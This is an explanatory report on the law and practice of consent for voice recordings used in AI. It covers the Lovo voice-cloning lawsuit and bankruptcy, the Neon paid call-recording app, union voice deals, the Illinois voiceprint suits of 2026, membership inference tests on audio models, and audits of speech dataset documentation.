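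This account comes from *Opinion and Order* (Oetken, 2025), a federal judge's ruling on Lovo's request to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true, and no trial has tested them. The actors estimated that customers could have used Lehrman's voice in hundreds of thousands of projects. At 100,000 projects, his fee would come to 1.2 cents per project.

### The 2025 ruling, claim by claim

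| Claim | Result in July 2025 | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of contract | Continues | The Fiverr messages could form a contract that limited use |
| New York publicity law | Continues | The law's protection of a "voice" covers a digital copy |
| New York consumer law | Continues | Lovo promised subscribers commercial rights it may not have had |
| Copyright in Sage's own recording | Continues | Lovo used part of the recording itself in promotion |
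| Copyright, training | Dismissed, but the actors could try again | The complaint did not explain how training works |
| Copyright, cloned speech | Dismissed | Copyright does not stop someone imitating a recording |
| Trademark and false advertising | Dismissed | The voices were the actors' product, not a brand |
| Fraud | Dismissed | It repeated the contract claim and showed no recoverable loss |
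| Other common-law claims | Dismissed | Mainly because New York's publicity law replaces them |

Lovo argued that the messages were too informal to form a binding contract and didn't name the parties. Oetken disagreed, at least for now, because the messages covered the work, the price and the limits on use, and the buyers' screen names could serve as signatures.

The messages matter because Fiverr's standard terms gave the actors much less protection. A buyer of a basic voice-over could use it "forever and for any purpose" except commercials and broadcast advertising, and had to pay extra for wider rights. Lovo admitted that it had not paid extra but argued that the basic licence allowed training, which would have been a reasonable argument under the standard terms alone. Oetken rejected it at this stage because the actors had plausibly alleged that their private messages overrode the licence.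 An actor who had taken the same job without asking questions would have had a weaker case.

Sections 50 and 51 of New York's Civil Rights Law prohibit using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. Lovo argued that these sections didn't cover digital replicas of living people, because the state had later passed a separate provision on replicas of dead performers. Judge Oetken replied that the legislature had no need to add living people, because courts had already applied the older sections to computer-generated images. Lovo's use of invented names for the clones didn't defeat the claim either.

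The deadline was a harder problem because people have one year to sue from first publication, and Lovo had published the voices well before May 2023. But a new publication restarts the one-year period, and Lovo's software kept producing new speech. This reasoning could help many people who discover a clone late, since they have no way of knowing when a company first put it on sale.

The consumer claim concerns Lovo's statement to paying subscribers that they had full commercial rights to what they generated. But under New York law, a subscriber who used the Kyle Snow voice in an advert could also be liable to Lehrman. The actors could bring this claim as competitors who had lost business.

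US copyright in a sound recording protects the recorded sounds, but not a new recording that imitates them, however closely. Oetken applied this rule to Lovo's clones, so copyright protected Sage when Lovo played her actual recording to investors, but not when its software read new words in her voice.

Training could still infringe copyright if it involved copying the recordings. The actors had said only that Lovo "used" their voices to train its model, and Oetken let them add detail. He didn't decide whether such training would be fair use, the US exception that allows some copying without the owner's permission.

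In their trademark claim, the actors argued that listeners would think they had endorsed Lovo. Oetken accepted that a voice can sometimes work like a trademark, but said clients hired these two for the sound itself. He worried that the actors' theory would let them sue a newcomer who happened to sound like them. Tushnet (2025), in *AI voice cloning opinion narrows claims to ROP* (the right of publicity), considers the opinion a useful guide to the law, though she might not agree with every detail.

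### Lovo's bankruptcy

The actors filed a new complaint on 31 July 2025. Lovo challenged the training claim again in its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed that September. The actors' reply, *Lehrman et al v. Lovo Inc* (2025), described how they thought Lovo had trained on their recordings and how this had affected the market for their work. Lovo's *Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025) called the claim "conclusory, speculative" and still too vague to show which rights the company had infringed.

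Oetken was due to hear the argument on 16 June 2026. On 27 May Lovo filed for Chapter 7 bankruptcy, in which a trustee closes a company down and sells its assets. Oetken paused the case the next day, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors' Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm's Bankruptcy* (2026). The court has therefore not ruled on whether training on the recordings infringed copyright, and no jury has heard the claims that survived.

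Lovo estimated its assets at $245,224 and its liabilities at $17,788. A company with those figures would not normally need to liquidate, so the liability estimate probably leaves out what Lovo might owe the actors. The Miami Herald's *AI voice cloning firm Lovo Inc. collapses in Chapter 7 bankruptcy* reports that the case is listed as one with little or nothing for creditors to recover, so the actors could collect almost nothing even if their legal claims succeed.

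The bankruptcy also leaves unclear who will get the voices. Lovo's *Notice of Bankruptcy* (2026) says the filing bars anyone from taking control of the company's property, which may include the recordings and the model. Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) explains that a trustee can sometimes sell assets "free and clear" of other people's claims, though uncertainty about what an AI company owns complicates such sales. A buyer who started selling the Kyle Snow voice again would probably still need Lehrman's written consent, because New York's law would apply to the buyer's own use of his voice. It would be harder for Lehrman to detect a buyer who used the recordings only for training.

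### Neon: phone calls at 15 cents a minute

Neon paid users 30 cents a minute to record calls with other Neon users and 15 cents a minute for calls with anyone else, up to $30 a day, according to Infopackets' *App Pays Users to Record Their Voice Calls*. A user calling only people without the app would have reached the daily limit after 200 minutes. Neon then sold the recordings to AI companies. Free Press Journal's *Viral iPhone App Neon Goes Offline After Major Security Breach* reports more than 75,000 downloads of the app in a single day.

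Neon's licence was far broader than the one Lovo had on Fiverr. BusinessGhana's *Neon, the No. 2 social app on the Apple App Store*, a reprint of TechCrunch's original report, reports that users gave Neon an exclusive, irrevocable and transferable right to sell, modify and distribute their recordings in any medium, including media not yet invented. Neon could pass these rights on to others, who could pass them on again, and it owed no royalties for later uses. The licence did not distinguish between training a speech recogniser and cloning the caller's voice.

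Neon said it removed names, email addresses and phone numbers before selling a recording, but the speaker's voice remained. Neon didn't say what buyers could do with the recordings. Malwarebytes' *Neon App pays users to record their phone calls* (2025) warned that Neon could still record calls after a user deleted the app, unless they also closed their account.

The person at the other end of the call was not paid and had not agreed to anything. Neon said that it recorded only the user's side unless both people had the app. One lawyer told TechCrunch that this was meant to avoid wiretap laws. Another suspected that Neon might record the whole call and remove the other person's words from the transcript. Even a recording of only the user's side can reveal a lot about the other person. For example, "I'm so sorry about the diagnosis, Karen, did they say how long you'll be off work?" gives Karen's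 name and suggests that she is ill and will miss work.

Within days of Neon's sudden success, TechCrunch reporters found that they could open other users' recordings and transcripts. Techlomedia's *Viral call recording app Neon pulled offline after major security flaw* (2025) reports that anyone with the right web link could download the audio, and that the flaw also exposed call logs with both people's phone numbers. The reporters found signs that some users had left the app running to secretly record real-world conversations for money.

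Neon's founder, Alex Kiam, took the servers down after TechCrunch contacted him. In his first message to users, he said Neon was adding "extra layers of security" but didn't mention the exposed calls. He later apologised and promised that the app would return "soon", according to Engadget's *Viral app Neon vows to return*. Users couldn't withdraw their earnings in the meantime, though 9to5Mac reports that Kiam assured them the money was safe.

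Neon appears to be operating again. *Would You Share Your Phone Calls With a Company to Make Money* (Aiello, 30 March 2026) describes it in the present tense as paying for calls that "consenting parties agree to record". If that is accurate, the other person on the call now has to agree too, which would fix the most obvious fault in the original design but would not limit what Neon can do with the recording afterwards.

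### What speech costs, and what a buyer can check

Most sales of commissioned speech are private, so the few known figures are hard to compare. The Fiverr jobs paid the actors $400 and $1,200, while Neon paid by the minute. The actors say ordinary voice-over work pays them hundreds to thousands of dollars a project.

Even at Neon's low rates, paying speakers costs far more than collecting recordings that are already online. A Neon user who talked for half of a call that paid 15 cents a minute would earn about $18 for each hour of their own speech. At that rate, a million hours would cost $18 million before Neon added any profit. MLCommons matched free recordings to their transcripts for about 6 cents per hour of audio.

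The prices developers pay are even harder to find. A non-member's licence for Switchboard-1 is listed at $3,000, or about $12 per hour of speech, but that is for a copy of an old corpus that many others also have. In 2024 Reuters reported, citing the head of a company that sells training data, that developers would pay $100 to $300 per hour of longer film. Neon's prices to AI companies don't appear to be public.

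A careful buyer can ask for the consent form, the version of the terms in force that day and proof of payment, all linked to the speaker's code. The buyer can also ask speakers to read a short consent statement aloud, and compare that voice with the rest of the recordings. But these checks have limits, as both cases show:

- A company buying Lehrman's recordings from Lovo could have checked the Fiverr order and the standard terms and concluded that almost any use was allowed. The promises that changed the deal were in private messages, which the seller had little reason to hand over.
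- A company buying from Neon could confirm that a user had accepted the terms, but not that every voice in the recording belonged to a user. A voice check might catch a secretly recorded stranger, if anyone ran one.

Sellers usually guarantee that they had consent, but a guarantee from a company like Lovo is worth little once the company is bankrupt. A buyer who wants real assurance should contact a sample of the speakers and ask what they were told. This would be easy for a studio project with ten actors, but with tens of thousands of phone users, the buyer would have to rely on a small sample and on the seller's willingness to put them in touch with speakers.

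### Narrow and broad consent

SAG-AFTRA, the American union for actors and broadcasters, has made separate deals with several voice companies since 2024. These deals show what speakers ask for when they can negotiate together. The companies include Replica Studios, which makes digital voices for video games; Narrativ, which connects advertisers with actors who license a copy of their voice; and Ethovox, which set out to build a general voice model from actors' recordings.

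| Term | Lehrman's messages, as alleged | Neon's 2025 terms | SAG-AFTRA agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named uses | Internal academic research | AI development in general | Film and television: a reasonably specific description of how a replica will be used |
| Cloning | Not mentioned, but outside the stated use | Not separated from training | Needs its own consent |
| Resale | Not allowed | Allowed, through any number of companies | Narrativ: the actor approves each advert |
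| Duration | No end date | Permanent | Replica Studios: the actor can refuse new works |
| Payment for later uses | None, since none were allowed | None | Narrativ: a price for each advert, at or above the union minimum; Ethovox: a share of revenue |
| Withdrawal | Not mentioned | Not allowed | Video games: actors can suspend consent to new material during a strike |

Lehrman asked careful questions about other uses of the scripts and about rearranging his words, which are the risks of ordinary editing, but he didn't ask about a synthetic voice. According to the complaint, neither actor knew what speech synthesis was. A union can employ people who understand it and can make sure every contract addresses it.

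The union's 2023 film and television contract requires consent for a digital replica but doesn't ban studios from training AI on members' performances. The Ethovox deal goes further by paying actors a session fee and then a share of revenue for as long as the model is in use. Such terms may be easier to agree on for a model built from a limited group of actors than for one trained on millions of hours of recordings, where each person's share would be tiny.

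Some voice actors object to such deals altogether. When SAG-AFTRA announced the Replica Studios agreement, several well-known game actors complained that nobody had asked them. They worry that licensed clones will take work from actors who refuse to be cloned, however well the contract treats those who accept. The union answers that companies will make synthetic voices anyway, and that without an agreement actors would have no control or pay. Both could be right, since consent protects the actors who sign but not colleagues who lose work as a result.

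Union contracts also bind only the companies that sign them, which leaves out most freelance work on sites like Fiverr. California and New York have tried to fill part of this gap with rules in force since January 2025. A clause allowing a digital replica is unenforceable if the replica would do work the person would otherwise have done, the contract lacks a reasonably specific description of the uses, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union. A freelancer in Sage's position could use this against a vague clause in a website's terms, but a Neon user probably couldn't, because a chat with a friend isn't work that the replica would replace.

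Developers have a fair argument for making consent to training permanent. They can't easily remove one speaker from a trained model, so a right to withdraw at any time would put the whole model at risk. But the argument doesn't apply to a named clone, which a company can stop offering, as Lovo says it did with Kyle Snow and Sally Coleman. A contract could therefore set a fixed fee for permanent consent to training and require separate consent to cloning, with an expiry date, payment for each use and a right to withdraw.

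## The Illinois voiceprint lawsuits of 2026

In May 2026, seven journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued nine technology companies, alleging that the companies had trained voice models on their recordings. Unlike the actors who sold recordings to Lovo, they had no agreement with the companies, so they can't argue that the companies broke a promise. They rely mainly on the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act, a 2008 law that requires a company to get a person's written permission before collecting their voiceprint. To win, they will have to show that the companies used their recordings and that training on a recording counts as collecting a voiceprint.

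### Who is suing, and over which models

All seven plaintiffs live in Illinois. Carol Marin and Phil Rogers are retired Chicago television journalists; Robin Amer, Alison Flowers and Yohance Lacour make investigative podcasts; and Lindsey Dorcus and Victoria Nassif narrate audiobooks. They are suing Adobe, Alphabet (with its subsidiary Google), Amazon, Apple, ElevenLabs, Meta, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Samsung. Common Dreams reports that Flowers is not part of the Amazon and Apple cases. Each suit is a proposed class action, so the plaintiffs also want to represent others whose voices the company allegedly took from recordings made in Illinois.

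*NVIDIA BIPA Complaint* (2026), by the plaintiffs' law firm Loevy + Loevy, gives the most detail about datasets. NVIDIA assembled about a million hours of speech, called Granary, from existing collections. These include YODAS and YouTube-Commons, both from YouTube, European Parliament recordings, and the LibriVox audiobooks in Libri-Light. NVIDIA used Granary to train Canary and Parakeet, which convert speech into text. In papers and model descriptions, it has also named smaller sources such as LibriTTS, LJ Speech, Common Voice and Fisher. But the plaintiffs say NVIDIA has never named the sources of the 70,000 hours of speech used to train Magpie TTS Flow, which can imitate a voice from a five-second sample.

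Apple has named one source of training data, LibriTTS. According to Loevy + Loevy's *Lacour v Apple Complaint* (2026), Apple used about 300 hours of it to train the base model for Personal Voice, a feature that lets people copy their own voice. The plaintiffs argue that 300 hours could not produce Siri's voices in more than 30 languages. They also point to a contract clause that let Apple use audiobook files from the distributor Findaway Voices for machine learning. Narrators said nobody had told them about the clause. Apple agreed to stop using the files this way in February 2023, after SAG-AFTRA intervened, but it has not said which audiobooks it had already used.

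The complaints against Google, Amazon and Meta name other models. The table draws on Loevy + Loevy's *Google BIPA Complaint* (2026), *Rogers v Amazon Complaint* (2026) and *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026), as well as the two above.

| Company | Models and products include | Training speech, according to the plaintiffs |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | Magpie TTS, PersonaPlex, Canary, Parakeet | About 1 million hours in Granary; 70,000 hours from unnamed sources for Magpie TTS Flow |
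| Google | Gemini Live, NotebookLM, Chirp 3 | "Hundreds of thousands of hours" from unnamed sources, then conversations between voice actors |
| Amazon | BASE TTS, Polly, Nova Sonic | 100,000 hours of "public-domain speech data" for BASE TTS; only broad categories for Nova Sonic |
| Apple | Siri, Personal Voice, Apple Books narration | 300 hours of LibriTTS for Personal Voice; no sources named for the others |
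| Meta | Voicebox, Audiobox, SeamlessM4T | Hundreds of thousands of hours |

Several of these companies already require consent when a customer clones a voice. Google makes the speaker record a statement that begins "I am the owner of this voice". NVIDIA tells users to clone only people who have agreed, and Amazon's terms for some services mention the Illinois Act. The plaintiffs treat this as evidence that the companies understood the rules and applied them only to other people. The Act applies to collecting a voiceprint, whether or not the company then clones anyone. It could therefore apply even if, as a company might argue, learning general patterns from thousands of speakers is different from copying one chosen person.

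### What the Act requires

Illinois residents have filed thousands of lawsuits under the Act, mostly against employers that used fingerprint timeclocks, according to Capitol News Illinois. Section 15 sets out five groups of duties, and the plaintiffs say the companies violated all five.

| Section | What a company must do | What the plaintiffs allege |
|---|---|---|
| 15(a) | Publish a written policy on how long it keeps voiceprints and when it destroys them | The companies have no such policy for people who aren't their users |
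| 15(b) | Tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release, all before collecting anything | Nobody told or asked them |
| 15(c) | Not sell voiceprints or otherwise profit from them | The companies sell products built on their voiceprints |
| 15(d) | Not disclose voiceprints without consent or another legal ground | The companies shared the models with suppliers, and NVIDIA published some for anyone to download |
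| 15(e) | Protect voiceprints with reasonable care | The companies failed to protect them from disclosure |

A signed release would permit collection, and consent can permit disclosure, but section 15(c) has no exception for consent. If a trained model contains voiceprints, a company might be unable to sell it even if every speaker had signed a release.

A person can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are higher. In 2023 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that each scan of an employee's fingerprint was a separate violation, which could make total damages enormous. The legislature responded in 2024 by limiting a person to one recovery when a company repeatedly collects the same identifier by the same method.

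Dorcus has recorded more than 200 audiobooks. If a company took her voiceprint from 200 of them and each book counted as a separate collection, she could have claimed 200 × $1,000 = $200,000 for negligence, or $1 million for recklessness, under the old rule for breaches of section 15(b) alone. After the amendment, she can claim $1,000 or $5,000 for those breaches. The plaintiffs cite an April 2026 appeals ruling, *Clay v. Union Pacific*, to argue that she can still recover once under each of the five subsections, which would give her $5,000 or $25,000 from each company.

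Damages for a whole class would still be large. In the Apple case, the plaintiffs estimate that the company took voiceprints from "hundreds of thousands" of people recorded in Illinois. If 200,000 people each recovered damages five times, the total would be $1 billion for negligence or $5 billion for recklessness.

The plaintiffs also want the court to make the companies name their sources, destroy the voiceprints, and destroy or retrain the models. Such an order would go much further than the 2023 order against Amazon, which let the company keep models it had already trained. But it would have limited effect on PersonaPlex, Canary and Parakeet, because NVIDIA can't recall the copies that people have downloaded.

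### Does training take a voiceprint?

The Act lists a voiceprint as a "biometric identifier" but doesn't define "voiceprint". It also protects "biometric information", meaning information based on an identifier and "used to identify an individual".

The plaintiffs argue that during training a model learns what makes each voice distinctive, such as its pitch, timbre and rhythm, and stores this in its parameters, the numbers that determine its output. On this view, the model would still contain their voiceprints even if the recordings were deleted.

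This overstates what the technical evidence shows. Magpie can imitate someone who was not in its training data from five seconds of audio, so the details of that voice must come from the sample. A model that can do this has learned how voices vary in general, and it may retain little that is specific to any one narrator. Google's Chirp 3 turns a customer's ten-second recording into a "voice cloning key", a string of text that represents the voice. The key closely resembles a voiceprint, but it represents the person being cloned, who has recorded a consent statement. It doesn't show that the model contains a similar key for everyone in its training data.

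The plaintiffs may have a better argument about specific steps in building a model. One such step is separating the speakers, which often involves computing voiceprints, as it did for Emilia. If a company ran such a tool on one of Marin's interviews, it made a numerical description of her voice, even if it deleted the numbers minutes later. NVIDIA also used speaker recognition models to compare voices while training Magpie. Apple's researchers gave the base model for Personal Voice a speaker code with each clip so that it could learn how the speakers differed. These codes come close to a separate record for each person, but the speakers were LibriVox volunteers, and none of the plaintiffs is known to be among them.

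The argument seems weakest for Canary and Parakeet. A speech recogniser has to identify words regardless of who is speaking, so it has less need to retain the details of any one voice.

A ruling against Meta in another case could help the plaintiffs. In *Delgado v. Meta*, an Illinois woman alleges that Meta collected voiceprints from Messenger users. In June 2026, a federal judge in California refused to decide the case in Meta's favour without a trial. According to Law360's *Meta Fails To Knock Out BIPA Voiceprint Privacy Claims*, the two sides still disputed whether Meta had obtained her recordings in a way that could identify her. *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, a commentary by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, concludes that companies face legal risk if their voice data could identify someone, even if they never use it for that. By this standard, a voiceprint made only to tell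 a host from a guest might carry the same risk.

The Illinois case over Alexa's Voice ID is simpler because Amazon made voiceprints to recognise its users. The proposed class was people in Illinois "for whom Amazon created a voiceprint", as Duane Morris quotes it. Amazon can presumably find those people in its account records, whereas a company that trained on scraped podcasts may have no list of speakers.

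### Conduct outside Illinois

Illinois courts generally apply a state law only to events that happened mainly in Illinois, unless the law says otherwise. The companies probably trained most of these models elsewhere. The plaintiffs list Google DeepMind research offices in Mountain View, New York and Princeton, among other places.

The plaintiffs give several reasons why the Act should still apply. They were in Illinois when they recorded their speech. The websites that carried their work identified them as Chicago journalists and performers, so the companies could have known where the recordings came from. The companies also sell the resulting products in Illinois. The duty to give notice is owed to the speaker, so a failure to notify a Chicago narrator arguably occurred in Chicago.

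The argument about notice seems the strongest for section 15(b), since the speaker should have received the written notice and signed the consent in Illinois. But it would let one state set rules for anyone in the world who downloads a podcast recorded there. Sales in Illinois are more relevant to the ban on profiting than to the original collection. The argument about websites depends on whether anyone read them. Software that downloads a million episodes may never collect the presenter's biography, and that information is usually lost once the audio is cut into clips.

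The plaintiffs define their class by where a recording was made rather than where the speaker lives now. An Ohio author interviewed in a Chicago studio could be a member, while a Chicago author interviewed in Ohio might not be. Speech corpora rarely include the recording location, so a company that wanted to comply would have to investigate every recording or treat them all as if they were made in Illinois.

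The plaintiffs accept that compliance would have limited the "speed and scale" of NVIDIA's work but don't regard that as an excuse. NVIDIA could have licensed recordings from narrators, who are easy to find and used to signing contracts. It would be much harder to license the voice of an ordinary person who speaks for ten seconds in someone else's video. A defender of scraping could argue that large speech corpora are unworkable if they require signatures from millions of unnamed people.

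### Proving that a recording was used

The plaintiffs claim "on information and belief" that the companies trained on their recordings, meaning they believe it but can't yet prove it. They say developers want recordings like theirs because they are long, clear and mostly feature one speaker. Apple's lawyers replied that the plaintiffs "allege only that their recordings are available on the internet", according to The American Bazaar's *Apple, Meta, and 7 tech giants face lawsuit over AI voice training* (2026).

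Apple is right that a recording can be suitable for training without having been used. But speakers can't search a secret dataset, so requiring firm proof at the start of a lawsuit would again favour the companies that disclose least.

The evidence also varies between plaintiffs. Apple sells audiobooks and Amazon owns the audiobook company Audible, so both probably had copies of Dorcus's and Nassif's work. The Findaway clause shows that Apple was interested in training on such files. There is less evidence for the journalists. Rogers mentions a YouTube interview about his career, and NVIDIA built much of Granary from YouTube collections.

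Dataset manifests, which list the files in a dataset, would be the most direct evidence. Rogers's lawyers may be able to look for the interview without NVIDIA's help, because YODAS and YouTube-Commons consist of videos under Creative Commons licences and identify each video. A match would be good evidence that NVIDIA had obtained the interview, though NVIDIA's filters might have removed it before training. The match would connect Rogers only to the speech recognisers trained on Granary, not to Magpie.

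An Illinois volunteer whose readings are in LibriTTS would have much better proof against Apple than any of the named plaintiffs has, because Apple has said it used the corpus. LibriVox readers put their recordings in the public domain, but giving up copyright is not obviously the same as signing the written release the Act requires.

Court-ordered disclosure, or discovery, could fill many of the gaps. The plaintiffs could ask for download logs, contracts and manifests, and have the companies search their files by name, web address or matching audio. As in *Thele v. Google*, they will usually get discovery only if their claims survive dismissal. If the files no longer have titles, the companies could search by voice, but that would mean computing voiceprints for everyone in the dataset, which is what the plaintiffs are complaining about.

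In *When a voice becomes data*, an October 2026 analysis for a privacy professionals' association, Yelovets asks whether an organisation can show how a voice "entered, moved through and left its systems". A company could also use good records to clear itself. If Apple never trained on Marin's broadcasts, a complete manifest would be a better defence than pointing out that she can't prove it did.

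### Testing the finished model

Without records, researchers can test the model itself using membership inference, which tries to determine whether a model was trained on a particular sample. A model tends to make smaller errors on examples it has already seen, so the simplest version labels a sample as training data if the model's error on it is below a chosen threshold.

In *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025), Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues tried several such tests on four models that generate sound or music. They knew which samples each model had trained on and which its developers had set aside for testing, so they could check every answer. They measured accuracy partly by the chance that a test would rank a random training sample above a random unseen one, which would be 50% for guessing.

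| Model | Training data | Best score on single samples | Samples needed when pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioGen | About 4,000 hours of audio | 55% | 900 |
| FIGARO | 176,000 files of written music | 52% | 300 |
| AudioLDM2 | 29,500 hours of audio | 55% | 300 |
| TANGO | 46,000 short clips | 71% | 20 |

A court would also care about false accusations. When the tests were set to wrongly flag only 1% of samples the model had not trained on, the best test identified about 17% of TANGO's training samples, but only 3.5% of AudioLDM2's and 1.4% of AudioGen's. Testing one podcast clip against a large model would therefore be close to useless.

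Pooling samples worked much better. This method, called dataset inference, compares a suspect collection with an equal number of samples that the model has definitely not seen. Proboszcz and colleagues ran several membership tests on every sample and combined the results into one score, with higher scores meaning that training was more likely. They then compared the two averages with a standard statistical test:

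*t* = (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √((*s*₁² + *s*₂²) / *n*)

Here *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the average scores of the suspect and unseen samples, *s*₁ and *s*₂ measure how much the scores vary within each group, and *n* is the number of samples in each. As *n* grows, a small but consistent difference produces a larger *t*. If the difference is half as big, the test needs about four times as many samples. The researchers counted a result as significant if a difference that large would appear by chance no more than 1% of the time.

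TANGO needed only 20 samples, probably because it was trained on so little data. AudioGen needed 900 ten-second samples, or two and a half hours of audio, which Proboszcz and colleagues note is more than most individual artists have. Audiobook narrators are an exception. If Dorcus's 200 books last ten hours each, she has 2,000 hours of recordings, or 720,000 ten-second clips.

The study is encouraging for the plaintiffs, but none of the experiments tested whether a speech model had trained on a particular narrator. Magpie TTS Flow also had more than twice as much training audio as AudioLDM2, which could weaken the signal. Dataset size isn't the only factor, though, since AudioGen had much less data than AudioLDM2 and still needed three times as many samples.

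The unseen samples would be a bigger obstacle, because they must resemble the suspect recordings in everything except whether the model trained on them. Dorcus could use audiobooks she recorded after a model was finished, but she might have bought a new microphone, changed her style or moved from thrillers to memoirs. Any of these differences could look like evidence of training. Unreleased chapters from the same recording sessions would be a better comparison, if she kept any. Proboszcz and colleagues want developers to set aside some data they never train on, so that outsiders can run fair tests.

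The tests also need detailed measurements from inside the model. Anyone can take these from PersonaPlex, because NVIDIA published it, but measuring a product available only through a website would probably require the company's cooperation or a court order. Finding no significant difference would not prove that the company had left the recordings out. If a plaintiff tested nine models that were not trained on her voice, the chance of at least one false accusation would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 9%, assuming the tests were independent.

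### The cases so far

Google and Meta asked the court to dismiss the claims against them at the end of July 2026, according to MediaPost's *Google, Meta Seek Dismissal Of Voice Actors' Suits* (2026). Meta says that it tells people how it uses their data and that the plaintiffs' claim is wrong. As of August, the nine cases were before seven judges in Chicago, and Apple had asked for one judge to take them all, as The American Bazaar reported. A single judge would avoid the risk of conflicting rulings on what a voiceprint is, but a mistake by that judge would affect every case until an appeals court corrected it. In October, Yelovets still described the allegations as unproven, and no ruling had been reported on whether training takes a voiceprint.

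David Greene, a former host on the US public radio network NPR, has got further with a different approach. He sued Google in California over a synthetic voice in NotebookLM, which can turn documents into podcast-style conversations. Greene still has to prove his case, but in October 2026 a judge overruled Google's demurrer, an argument that a claim should fail even if all the alleged facts are true (Coats, 2026, *Google Must Answer Former NPR Host's AI Voice Claims In Court*).

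Greene's claim concerns a voice that the public can hear, so a jury could compare it with his broadcasts. A resemblance would not prove that Google trained on those broadcasts. Google has said that it refined the model behind NotebookLM on conversations between voice actors, and one of those actors might sound like Greene. But he may not need to prove training. In 1988 a federal appeals court, applying California law, let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over an advert in which another singer had deliberately imitated her. A claim like Midler's suits a well-known presenter who recognises his own voice in a product, but it would do little for a narrator whose recordings helped to train a model that never sounds like her.

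## What audits find missing from speech datasets, and the datasheets proposed

The journalists and narrators suing in Illinois can't easily prove that a company trained on their recordings, because the companies have disclosed so little. Makers of public datasets usually publish at least a paper, a web page or a licence. Three groups of researchers have audited these documents and found large gaps. Licences often omit the restrictions on the source recordings, and descriptions of scraped speech hardly ever mention consent. Other researchers want dataset makers to fill the gaps with a datasheet, a document that answers a fixed list of questions about how they made the dataset and how others may use it.

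### Licences looser than their sources

*Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (Longpre, Singh and colleagues, 2024) traces nearly 4,000 public datasets to their sources. Its researchers belong to the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group. The audit covers 95 speech corpora from 1990 to 2024, including Switchboard, LibriSpeech and Common Voice. Together they contain about 775,000 hours of transcribed audio. All have speech recognition as a main task, so the audit omits speaker recognition corpora such as VoxCeleb.

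For each corpus, the researchers recorded whether the licence allows commercial use. They then traced the data to its original sources, sometimes through a chain of code repositories, websites and papers, and recorded those sources' terms too. They called a source restricted if its terms forbid commercial use, automated copying, AI development or use in general. A corpus with several sources got the label of the strictest one.

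By hours, 26% of the speech has a licence that limits it to non-commercial or academic use, while 78% has a restricted source. Even if every hour with a restrictive licence also came from a restricted source, that would leave

78% − 26% = 52%

of the speech with a source restriction that the dataset's own licence does not show. This is the minimum, because any less overlap would leave more hours in that position. The audit's detailed results put the actual share at 54.7%, or about 424,000 hours.

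| | Share of the 95 corpora | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Licence limits use to non-commercial or academic purposes | 32.6% | 26.2% |
| Source is restricted | 23.2% | 78.6% |
| Licence allows commercial use, but source is restricted | 7.4% | 54.2% |
| Licence and source both allow commercial use | 27.4% | 5.4% |

A few very large corpora cause most of the mismatch. Only seven of the 95 corpora combine a commercial licence with a restricted source, but they contain more than half of all the hours. A developer who needs hundreds of thousands of hours will probably meet this problem, since YouTube supplies 69% of the speech, but a student who needs a small corpus probably won't.

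These figures count openly licensed YouTube videos as restricted because YouTube's terms forbid outside companies to crawl the site, even when an uploader has chosen a Creative Commons licence. Longpre and colleagues treat the enforceability of such terms as an open legal question and leave developers to set their own standards, so the figures don't mean that more than half of public speech data is illegal to use. The audit measures how much a developer would miss by reading only the licence, but not whether speakers consented, which is separate from a website's terms.

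Until about 2017, most speech data came from telephone calls, audiobooks and people recorded specifically for datasets, but internet video has dominated since 2018. The older methods gave dataset makers more chances to deal directly with speakers. Longpre and colleagues found no licence or statement of intended use for 14% of the speech corpora.

### What the documents say about speakers

Hutiri and colleagues at Sony AI audited 114 voice datasets, including video collections as well as speech corpora. They began with datasets that had more than ten citations, followed references to others, and added some recent or poorly documented ones they knew to be important. Their checklist, TEDI (Trustworthy and Ethical Dataset Indicators), has 143 indicators, each phrased as a question about a dataset's documents.

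Nine of the questions concern consent, including whether the documents mention that people agreed, whether the agreement was informed, and whether someone can withdraw after collection has finished. An auditor can answer "not applicable", "no", "yes" or "yes with evidence or justification". If a paper states that taking part was voluntary, the answer is "yes", and if it also reproduces the message that participants received, the auditor can add "with evidence". "No" means only that the documents don't mention the point.

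The researchers also classified how each dataset's makers obtained its main material. The shares add up to more than 100% because some datasets combine methods.

| Method | What it means | Share of datasets | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped | Software copies material from the internet in bulk | 30% | Emilia |
| Derived | Makers reuse an existing collection | 25% | Libriheavy |
| Direct collection | Makers record people whose identity they know | 23% | Mixer's laboratory interviews |
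| Crowdsourced | Paid workers or volunteers contribute, usually anonymously | 11% | Common Voice |
| Sampling | Makers select items by a rule or for convenience | 8% | A choice of particular audiobooks |
| Proprietary | Makers own the material, buy it or obtain it by agreement | 7% | A broadcaster's archive |
| Synthetic | Software generates the material | 2% | Artificial voices |

Makers of datasets under 10 hours mostly recorded people directly, while makers of those above 1,000 hours mostly used scraping. However, Golos, a 1,240-hour Russian corpus, came mostly from a crowdsourcing platform, Common Voice has more than 30,000 hours from volunteers, and the largest derived corpora reuse LibriVox audiobooks. Large corpora can be built without scraping, but this takes either money or many volunteers.

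Hutiri and colleagues compared the methods by category of question instead of reporting all 143 answers. A dataset got credit for a whole category if its documents satisfied one question in it. A single sentence saying that speakers agreed, without saying to what, would earn full credit for consent.

Even under this generous rule, documents for scraped datasets contained almost nothing on any ethical topic except ownership and licensing. Consent and privacy were "conspicuously absent" from both scraped and derived datasets. Makers who recorded people directly or used crowdsourcing reported more. Over half of the crowdsourced datasets documented some form of control for participants, such as letting them describe themselves instead of having researchers assign labels.

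Missing information about consent is harder to interpret in derived datasets. LibriVox tells its volunteer readers frankly what they are giving up, but someone who makes a new corpus from their audiobooks may not repeat this. The information may still exist in a source one or two steps back, where a developer is unlikely to look. For scraped data, there is often no earlier record of consent to find.

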